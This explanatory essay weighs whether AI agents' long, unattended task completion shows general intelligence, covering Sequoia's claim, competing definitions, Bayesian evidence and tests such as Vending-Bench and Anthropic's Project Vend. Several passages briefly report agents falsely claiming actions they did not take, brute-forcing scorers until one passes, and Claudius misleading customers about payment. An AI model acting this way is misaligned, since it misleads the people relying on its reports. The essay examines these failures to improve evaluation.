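# Criteria for judging whether multi-step goal pursuit shows general intelligence

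## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose competence extends across many kinds of task, including tasks that are new to it. Researchers define it in several incompatible ways and disagree about what would show that a system has it. Much of the recent argument concerns AI systems that now finish, mostly unattended, work that takes skilled people hours or days, such as finding a fault in a large program. Such work requires multi-step goal pursuit, which means acting through many dependent steps, under stated constraints, to bring about a stated or inferred outcome. Some investors, executives and researchers take success at it as a sign of general intelligence, while others think something narrower explains that success.

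### Sequoia's argument

The claim appears in its plainest form in an essay of January 2026, Sequoia Capital's *2026*, subtitled *This is AGI*. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and Sequoia Capital's website lists Pat Grady and Sonya Huang as the authors. AGI, they write, is "the ability to figure things out", and agents that work for long stretches on their own have it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

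1. A person who can figure things out has some baseline knowledge, can reason over it, and can iterate: try something, notice that it failed, try something else.
2. AI systems have acquired the same three abilities. Knowledge came from pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and it powered the first ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning came from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did in late 2024. Iteration came with Claude Code and other coding agents around the turn of 2026.
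3. Anything with these three abilities can figure things out.
4. The ability to figure things out is AGI, so long-running agents are AGI.

Grady and Huang write that an AI that can figure things out has all three abilities. That makes the abilities necessary, but the conclusion requires them to be sufficient, which Grady and Huang never state. A system could know a great deal, reason well and iterate persistently in software, where a failed test reveals a mistake within seconds, and still do badly at tasks that give no such feedback.

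Grady and Huang's main example is a recruiting job. A founder asks an agent to find someone to lead developer relations who is technically respected and enjoys using Twitter. The agent searches job titles on LinkedIn, finds that titles don't show who is good, and turns to conference talks on YouTube. It compares the speakers with their Twitter accounts, looks for people who have lately posted less (a possible sign of restlessness at work), rules out two of the last three candidates and drafts an email to the third. This takes 31 minutes. Grady and Huang name neither the founder nor the agent, and the story ends before any reply to the email, so the example is more useful for explaining the claim than as evidence for it.

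"We are investors," they write, disclaiming any authority to propose a technical definition. They admit that agents hallucinate, lose context and sometimes confidently go in the wrong direction. In an earlier essay for Sequoia Capital, *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, they suggested that general intelligence might require a certainty in reasoning that language can't provide.

They care more that the work gets done than how. That is reasonable for a founder who wants a shortlist, but it is a problem for a claim about general intelligence. Calling a system "general" implies that it can do tasks nobody has tried yet, and how it did earlier tasks is the best guide to how it will do those.

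Lewis Liu, an investor and AI scientist, pressed this point the same month in a newspaper column, *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*. He called Sequoia a major investor in OpenAI and described showing several models, including ChatGPT 5.2, a Wikipedia page about the Greenland crisis then under way. Every model responded that the page was a fabrication. Liu prefers the label "Artificial Narrow Intelligence". His test proves little about current agents, because it consisted of one person's chats about the news rather than a long task, and the models have since been replaced. But he was right to test them on a situation unlike anything in the training data.

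It is also somewhat unclear whether the claim is about the model alone or the model together with its supporting software. Grady and Huang credit the new ability to persist at tasks partly to training and partly to software that compensates for a model's known weaknesses. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that Huang named models, tools and harnesses as three ingredients of the year's progress at the firm's April 2026 event.

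### Model, harness and the rest: a trip to Lisbon

Suppose someone asks an AI system to arrange a four-day trip to Lisbon for two people in May, for at most €1,200 total and with no flight before 8 a.m.

The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. On its own it can write an itinerary but can't book anything. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools, prompts and control loop. Here it provides a web browser and a payment form, keeps a file with the running total, feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next action. The model and harness together make an *agent*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

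In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) assign every result to a still wider unit, the configured system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment (in this case the airline and hotel websites) and U the user or institution that delegates the job. Changing the commands available to the model can change the outcome even when the model stays the same.

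A *run* is one complete attempt, from the first search to the last confirmation. A *stage* is a part of the task whose completion someone can check separately, such as finding flights, choosing a hotel or paying. The budget and departure time are *constraints*, which make the stages depend on each other. A cheap flight that lands at midnight may require a taxi and leave too little money for the hotel, so the agent has to plan ahead or revise earlier choices.

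The *scorer* is the test, program or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. A scorer can wrongly pass an agent by relying on what the agent says it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A scorer can also wrongly fail an agent. On a flight-booking problem in a test called τ2-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the scorer marked it as a failure.

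A single successful run shows that a system can do something, but not that it usually does. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per run has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### How much a success is worth

Grady and Huang observe that generally intelligent people can work alone for hours, fixing their mistakes as they go, and that agents now do the same. This doesn't prove that agents are generally intelligent, just as a fever doesn't prove that someone has flu. It may still be good evidence, and how good depends on what else could produce the same behavior.

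The relevant rule is the law of likelihood. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, an observation supports one hypothesis over an incompatible one exactly when the observation is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* adds the step from there to belief, which is to multiply the prior odds by the ratio:

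odds after = odds before × P(success, if the system is generally intelligent) ÷ P(success, if the rival explanation is true)

A rival explanation accounts for the success without general intelligence. In an example with invented numbers, an agent books the Lisbon trip within budget, which a generally intelligent system would do 90% of the time. The rival explanation is familiarity. The training data contain thousands of Lisbon itineraries, and a system that merely recombines them would succeed 60% of the time. The success therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is generally intelligent by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises a starting probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 27%.

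Suppose the examiner now adds a control by inventing a country with its own railways, fare rules and public holidays. Old itineraries are useless there, so the recombining system's chance of success drops to 10%. If the generally intelligent system still succeeds 90% of the time, a success multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 9, and the same person's confidence in it rises from 20% to 69%.

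The control also makes failure more informative. Failing the ordinary task divides the odds of general intelligence by 4 (0.1 against 0.4), while failing in the invented country divides them by 9 (0.1 against 0.9). The 90% success rate for a generally intelligent system is a guess, and the control may change it. If the unfamiliar setting lowers it to 50%, a success multiplies the odds by 5 instead of 9.

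Repetition is a poor substitute for a control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that multiplying the odds for each success requires outcomes that are independent under each hypothesis. If they were, ten ordinary successes would each multiply the odds by 1.5, for a total of about 58. Under familiarity they aren't independent, because training data that cover Lisbon probably cover Porto and Madrid as well. After the first success, the other nine are almost as probable under familiarity as under general intelligence, so the total stays close to 1.5.

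Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes a similar point with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and first examined later. Examining more emeralds before that date can't separate the two descriptions. Reynolds argues that passing tests in law, mathematics and coding is similarly consistent with both a general capability and narrower hypotheses, on which performance depends on familiar interfaces or overlap with the training data. To choose between them, an evaluator has to vary the suspected condition or sample the cases that the claim is about.

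The arithmetic is less precise than it looks. The law of likelihood compares incompatible hypotheses, but a generally intelligent system may also have a helpful harness, so each rival hypothesis has to mean "this explains the success, and the system is not generally intelligent". Strict likelihoodists, who report the ratio and leave prior odds to each reader, want hypotheses that fix exact probabilities, and "general intelligence" fixes none. Classical statisticians, who follow Fisher or Neyman and Pearson, reject the law altogether. Rough bounds are still useful, because a reader who can't tell whether familiarity would produce success half the time or two thirds of the time can see that the success is weak evidence of general intelligence in either case.

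This way of counting bears on the common complaint that sceptics ask more of machines than of people. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour and should do the same for AI. Their case doesn't rest on long goal pursuit, since they hold that a system could be intelligent even if it acted only when asked. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that knowing how an answer was produced is legitimate evidence, because an enormous look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence.

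Maudlin is right that the same performance counts for more from a person than from a machine. When a person plans a trip unaided, we can rule out several rival explanations from the start, since nobody has read every travel site on the web. He goes further and says that no output alone could ever persuade him. The likelihood comparison doesn't require that, because controls can rule out the same explanations for a machine.

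### Seven rival explanations

Defeating one rival leaves the others standing, so a success needs several checks.

| Rival explanation | In the Lisbon example | Check that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer accepted a run that missed the goal | The agent reports a booking that doesn't exist | Inspect the end state, using evidence from outside the agent's own account |
| Many easy steps | The job is forty simple forms, none depending on another | Vary length and difficulty separately, and compare stages with full runs |
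| Familiarity from training | The web is full of Lisbon itineraries | Set the task in a world that the training data can't contain |
| A fixed routine | The agent always books flights, then a hotel, then pays | Change a condition so that the routine fails, for instance by cancelling the flight midway |
| Harness or human help | The harness blocks any payment over budget, or the user steps in | Hold the model fixed and vary the harness, then the reverse; log every human intervention |
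| Brute search against a scorer | The agent submits combinations until the checker accepts one | Cap the attempts and withhold the score |
| Skill confined to one domain | The agent books trips well and can do little else | Give the same agent, unchanged, tasks of quite different kinds |

Some direct evidence supports familiarity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven frontier models on 36 long research and development tasks in *Beyond Final Scores*. The models devised and carried out workable solutions, but the strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques, and new methods were rare. Most competent engineers also work this way, so the finding is stronger evidence against the models' originality than against their general intelligence.

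It is harder to tell whether long tasks are merely many easy steps. *UltraHorizon* (2025) let agents experiment without limit in a grid world and varied the number of hidden rules they had to infer. Scores fell from 34.4 with one rule to 5.62 with five. Adding rules gives agents more to work out as well as more to do, so the experiment doesn't quite isolate length. It does suggest that stringing steps together was itself difficult for the models tested, which are now old.

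Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes to an agent's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, argues that on long tasks, among comparable models, the harness explains more of the variation in scores than the model does. It proposes testing this by varying each while holding the other fixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found no controlled comparison of this kind in the work it covered. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that one small procedural change raised an agent's average score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but it also cites an earlier study in which a better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the agent's design.

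Small defects can also mislead. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, from the software vendor Arize, describes a newer model that seemed much better than its predecessor because one of its habits happened to avoid a fault in the harness. After an engineer fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

Brute search works because each retry raises the chance of at least one success. An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts (another invented figure) has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and if the scorer reveals which attempt passed, the agent doesn't need to understand why. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) is a test world without this feedback. The agent has a budget of 200 actions, receives instrument readings but no score or hint, and must finish by predicting the result of an intervention it has never seen.

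More tests can help reveal whether a system's skill is confined to one domain, but tests that agree with one another may share a mistake. They should therefore be judged on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes an imaginary benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose makers claim that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other such benchmarks also do well on theirs. If the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, that agreement counts against the new one.

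## Deciding which meaning of general intelligence is claimed

Two people can agree about everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they mean different things by the term. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collect some seventy definitions and write that it is hard to argue that any one of them is objectively correct. Anyone who claims that an agent is generally intelligent still has to choose one, because a result that is strong evidence under one definition may be almost no evidence under another.

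As a test case, suppose a bicycle-rental firm asks an agent to replace its booking system, a job that would take an experienced engineer a week. The agent does the job unattended, and the new system works. Assume for now that someone has checked this properly.

### Achieving goals in many environments

The phrase "general intelligent action" comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote their 1976 hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is, roughly, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, as a computer does. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action. A system capable of it can act in ways that suit its ends and the demands of its surroundings in any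 real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

The booking project is fairly demanding, but it is only one real situation, which is far from "any". The hypothesis doesn't show that the agent could handle the rest, because it concerns the kind of machine that could act this way, and running on a computer doesn't show that a particular agent does.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into a formula. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which returns observations and rewards. The agent's goal is to collect reward, and no environment can pay out more than 1 in total. The agent's universal intelligence is

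Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments contribute most to the sum. Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple hypotheses as part of intelligence, and they chose this weighting to reward agents that have it.

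Oddly, this weighting means that a long project itself adds practically nothing to an agent's score, however well the agent does. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe can add at most 1/1,024. The rental firm's code, customers and payment provider would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, and even a 1,000-bit environment can add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the basic agent can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. The booking project might still be indirect evidence if an agent that can do it would probably also do well in a great many simpler environments. But testing that directly with a few hundred small, unfamiliar games would be quicker.

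Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence score, because the measure depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter had already compared it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence meets it. That is a fair defence of the definition, but anyone who relies on the measure still has no score to report. Legg and Hutter also concede that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

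### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles used to test AI systems, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence has no universal scale and is always relative to some scope of tasks. In his view, people are specialists too. They are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He says they are also bad at planning more than a few years ahead.

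For Chollet, a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it started with, what it has experienced and how hard it was to generalize. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the total is an average over the tasks in the scope, weighted by how much each one matters. *Priors* are the share of the task's shortest solution that the system already contains at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program already works on the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the task's contribution.

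An example with invented numbers shows how much this differs from counting successes. Two agents deliver equally good booking systems. The first has seen hundreds of such systems in training, which gives it priors of 0.8, experience of 0.1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.1. The second has seen very few, with priors of 0.2, experience of 0.2 and a difficulty of 0.7. The first scores 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11, while the second scores 0.7 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.75, which is about sixteen times as high.

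Finishing a project shows that an agent is skilled, but we can't tell whether it is intelligent without knowing what was in its training data. Chollet distinguishes a skilled program from the process that created it, and counts only the process as intelligent. When an agent only applies what it learned in training, the intelligence is attributed to the training process. But an agent that learns a firm's unusual pricing rules during the week, and on Thursday avoids a mistake it made on Monday, is doing some of the learning itself.

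Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, deny that efficiency matters. A commenter on Daily Nous quotes their comparison with chess, in which a master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but Chollet's main point is that skill and intelligence are different, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who agrees with him. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes the more moderate view that efficient learning is certainly a manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably includes more.

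### Comparing the system with people

In a 2023 post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree and measuring it in time. A "t-AGI" is a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t to do the task. Ngo's examples of one-day tasks include developing a new app and negotiating a business deal. His examples of one-month tasks include founding a startup and writing a new operating system. The booking project lies between the two.

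The time limit applies only to the human experts, and the machine can take any amount of time. That an agent "worked for a week" is therefore relevant only if an expert would also have needed a week. The definition also requires the machine to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, and success on one project shows neither. A one-week AGI would have to outdo most engineers, negotiators, scientists and event planners at whatever they can do in a week. The evaluator METR also publishes time horizons in human working time, but they describe a particular set of tasks rather than most cognitive tasks.

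Ngo does give a reason to think that length is informative, which is that longer episodes take a model further from anything it saw in training. A commenter replied that this depends on how the time is spent. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of lidar (a laser range-finder) might each take a person a month, but the research requires developing concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together than one would otherwise think. Building a booking system is more like summarising the book than doing the lidar research, since programmers have already written thousands of such systems.

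*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades performance and breadth separately. The performance grades, from lowest to highest, are "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman". Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An agent could earn an "expert" grade for its performance on the booking project without showing anything about its breadth.

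*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and tests each with adapted versions of psychological tests for people. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. Both models are now old, but the weakness is still relevant to judging long runs. A model that retains nothing can finish a week-long project if its harness saves notes and shows them to it again. The model would still fail the memory test, even though the agent as a whole could keep track of the project.

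### Where the verdicts part

The difference between the definitions is clearest when one detail of the project changes. The rental firm's software is now written in a programming language that the firm invented and never published, and the agent has to learn it from the manual.

| Definition | Ordinary project | Same project, unpublished language |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon: appropriate action in any real situation | Success in one situation | Success in one harder situation |
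| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Almost no weight | Still almost no weight, though better indirect evidence |
| Chollet: efficient acquisition of skill | Skill, perhaps with little intelligence | Much stronger evidence, because priors fall and difficulty rises |
| Ngo: beating most experts given time t | One task with t of about a week | One task with a longer t, because the experts must learn the language too |
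| Morris and colleagues: performance and breadth | High performance, breadth unknown | High performance, plus some evidence of learning new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten cognitive domains | Indirect evidence on a few domains | Stronger evidence on reasoning, and on memory if the harness keeps no notes |

The change matters most under Chollet's definition. Ngo's definition registers it indirectly, as a longer task. This is a weakness because more routine work can also make a project take an expert longer, and t doesn't separate the two cases.

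No definition in the table makes a single long run sufficient for general intelligence, so a claimant whose only evidence is long runs needs either a different definition or more evidence. Sequoia's "ability to figure things out" sounds closest to Chollet's definition, because both concern coping with the unfamiliar. But Sequoia offers finished work as evidence, which on Chollet's account shows skill rather than intelligence.

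### The exchange in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They sort the evidence into three tiers: a "Turing-test" tier for adequate conversation, an expert tier for olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and a superhuman tier for revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think current language models have reached the expert tier and that few people ever get beyond it.

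Their best premise is that no individual can do everything. If a requirement would disqualify most people, it can't be a requirement for general intelligence. This rules out many objections, including those based on a lack of perfect reliability or mastery of every field.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse their opponents of confusing success at individual tasks with flexibility in new conditions. Their best premise is that very different processes can produce the same output. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as the people. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment while the models remained confident, a difference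 that comparing the ratings alone would have hidden.

This directly answers the demand for equal treatment. People and models that reach the same score in different ways may perform very differently once conditions change, so wanting more evidence about the models isn't a double standard. The rest of their evidence is weaker. They give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs of people, and could do the same with photographs they had never seen, as behavior that doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. The pigeons did generalize, though, even if their behavior may not imply either of those. Their evidence also includes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which depends on what is profitable to automate as well as on what AI can do.

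Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that Chen and colleagues have abandoned the original meaning of AGI, and they give Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of that meaning. But Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by behavior alone, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to. Legg and Hutter's formula in *Universal Intelligence* puts no limits on an agent's internal workings. The historical argument therefore supports requiring breadth but not the right mechanism.

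Chen's side has a good answer to the charge that models succeed only at familiar tasks, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues concede that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. If a problem was really open, its solution wasn't in the training data. The critics can respond that a new problem in an old field is more familiar than a new kind of task. The disagreement is then about how new a task has to be, which people can at least test.

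Other critics focus on the wording. Daniel Story objects on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss tasks that require a body as "anthropocentric". *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes them for slipping from general intelligence to AGI, and concludes that the bigger problem is the question they ask.

Vannacci (2026) sets a much stricter standard in *AI and the human mind*, a later letter to *Nature*. To establish AGI, one would have to show that a system's known generative mechanism can't fully account for its behavior. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since some mechanism produces everything a machine does. People would fail it too if neuroscience could fully explain their behavior.

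Neither side would learn much from the booking project. Chen and colleagues think that current models are already generally intelligent, whether or not they work unattended. Their critics would see the project as one more success at a well-known kind of task, though the version with the unpublished language might make them reconsider. An investor who cites Chen and colleagues to support the claim that *long-running* agents are AGI is therefore adopting their conclusion but not their argument for it.

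### Measuring generality without "intelligence"

One way to avoid this dispute is to stop using the word "intelligence". *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) recommends evaluating generality instead, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs. It identifies three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that we want systems that can do many things (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (realism). It argues that evaluation needs only generality.

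Part of the support for this is data showing that models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles don't always do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. That is a problem for anyone who uses ARC to predict popularity, but less clearly for ARC itself, because voters may like an answer for its tone.

Their main thought experiment is flawed because it doesn't show how a robot would do at a sport it hasn't practised, such as tennis. In it, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The "generality engineer" optimizes for all three sports, while the "stability engineer" optimizes for handball and badminton and ends up with a robot that fails at polo. Since the general robot has practised polo, the comparison shows only that training on three sports covers more than training on two.

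The mathematics has problems too. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a system's average performance over a distribution of tasks. They then point out, correctly, that an average can hide important differences, since one system might fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. So they propose looking at the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h. They calculate its spread S and define generality as Γ:

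S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and Γ = 1/S

where h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success. A small spread is supposed to indicate general ability, and a large one scattered or specialised success.

A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of about 0.29 and a generality score of about 3.5. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder has a spread of about 9.1 and a score of about 0.11. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, yet it is rated 32 times less general. Unreliability also raises the score, since halving a system's success rate at every level of difficulty increases it by 41%. The formula needs at least to correct for the overall success rate, and its result needs to appear next to a separate figure for how difficult the solved tasks are.

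Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in predicting performance on unseen tasks by a factor of about √n. Midway through the proof, one part of their error bound shrinks as the number of test items per task grows, and another shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. The final bound shrinks as the product of the two numbers grows, which doesn't follow. The distinction between items and tasks matters for long runs, because they are expensive and evaluators tend to have only a few different ones. A thousand runs of the booking project would measure an agent's success at that project very precisely, but wouldn't reduce the error that comes from sampling only one task.

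These errors don't refute the proposal. A firm choosing an agent would do better to ask how often the agent succeeds at the kinds of work the firm has, and doesn't need to settle whether the agent is intelligent. Dhar and colleagues are also right that scores on tasks with overlapping demands can correlate even if no single capacity underlies them.

An average score over a distribution of tasks is less helpful for a claim about tasks that nobody has tried yet. Using it to predict performance on untested tasks relies on drawing them from the same distribution as the tested ones, and somebody has to choose that distribution. If it contains mostly booking systems, a high average may reflect familiarity with such systems. A truly new kind of task may fall outside the distribution, and an evaluator then needs another reason to expect success, such as evidence about how the system learns.

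## Setting a long goal and checking that it was reached

Under the definitions above, no single project can show whether a system is generally intelligent. Several people have nonetheless proposed a single goal as a test, because they think some goals require so many abilities that only a generally intelligent system could reach them. Such a test can fail if the system finds a narrower route than the proposer had in mind, or if an evaluator wrongly concludes that the system reached the goal.

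### Coffee, a degree, a job and a million dollars

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a test in which a machine enters an average American home and makes coffee. It has to find the coffee machine, the coffee, some water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a test in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and earns a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, proposed in 2005 that we measure progress by the share of ordinary paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

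Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million. He meant this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI, so anyone who uses it as a test of AGI is claiming more for it than he did.

| Goal | Abilities it requires | Narrow routes | Role of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Vision, movement, handling objects, everyday knowledge | Practise on the few types of coffee machine that most homes have | Some, because kitchens differ |
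| Earn a degree | Years of study, writing, exams, work with other students | Pick courses with essays and exams like those in the training data | Little, because dozens of grades average out |
| Do paid jobs | Whatever each job needs, including learning it | Build a separate program for each job, or count only desk jobs | Little, if the sample of jobs is large |
| Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Research, planning, negotiation, selling, bookkeeping | Gamble, defraud people, or repeat one profitable trick | A great deal |

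In January 2024, a humanoid robot from Figure AI learned to operate a Keurig coffee machine by watching video demonstrations. This impressive result is only a partial pass of Wozniak's coffee test, because most of the test's difficulty comes from working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Of these tests, only Nilsson's includes breadth in its score. But a hundred programs that each do one job would score as well as one system that does all hundred. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn a job as people do, and a high score on his test is evidence of general intelligence only if the test requires such a system.

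Luck matters most in Suleyman's test, and we can work out roughly how much. Suppose a program does nothing but gamble at fair odds until it has either $1 million or nothing. Fair bets keep its average balance at $100,000, so if it reaches $1 million with probability p, then

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $100,000

and p is 10%. (A casino's cut makes it slightly lower.) If we guess that a generally intelligent system would succeed half the time, one success multiplies the odds in favour of general intelligence over gambling by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. That is decent evidence if there was only one attempt. But ten gamblers have a 65% chance of producing at least one millionaire, and we are more likely to hear about the millionaire than about the nine who went broke.

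Repetition helps more here than it did with the Lisbon trips, because each of a gambler's attempts is independent of the others. A gambler would succeed three times in a row once in a thousand tries and the capable system once in eight, so three straight successes multiply the odds that the system is capable rather than gambling by 125. They don't help rule out fraud or a trick that works every time.

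### Vending machines and shops

The best-known test similar to Suleyman's is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has a year to make as much money as it can. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days. The agent looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

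In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Opus 5's average has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, so its lead over Opus 4.7 may be chance.

Each of the ten best models multiplied its stake by more than the factor of ten that Suleyman wanted, and Astra multiplied its stake by 31. The ratio means little with such a small stake, because a vending machine's income depends on its customers rather than on the owner's capital. It is better to compare the models with what a person could earn. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year, and Astra made about a quarter of that.

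Another useful comparison is with a program that has no AI. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which researchers at Princeton had agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, support tickets and complaints. Only three models ended with more money than they started with, and a simple fixed rule beat nearly all the models tested. The rule isn't generally intelligent, so matching its earnings is little evidence that a model is.

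Agents have done worse with real customers. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat program. It lost money. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, told customers for a while to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

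One failure is especially relevant to long goals because Claudius had the right information and made a sensible decision, but didn't stick to it. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase went much better, with weeks at a loss largely disappearing. Claudius now ran on newer models (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), could always see what its stock had cost, and had a customer database and a web browser. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its manager and cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but tripled the number of refunds. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains.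 With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

Anthropic writes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked every purchase before payment. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

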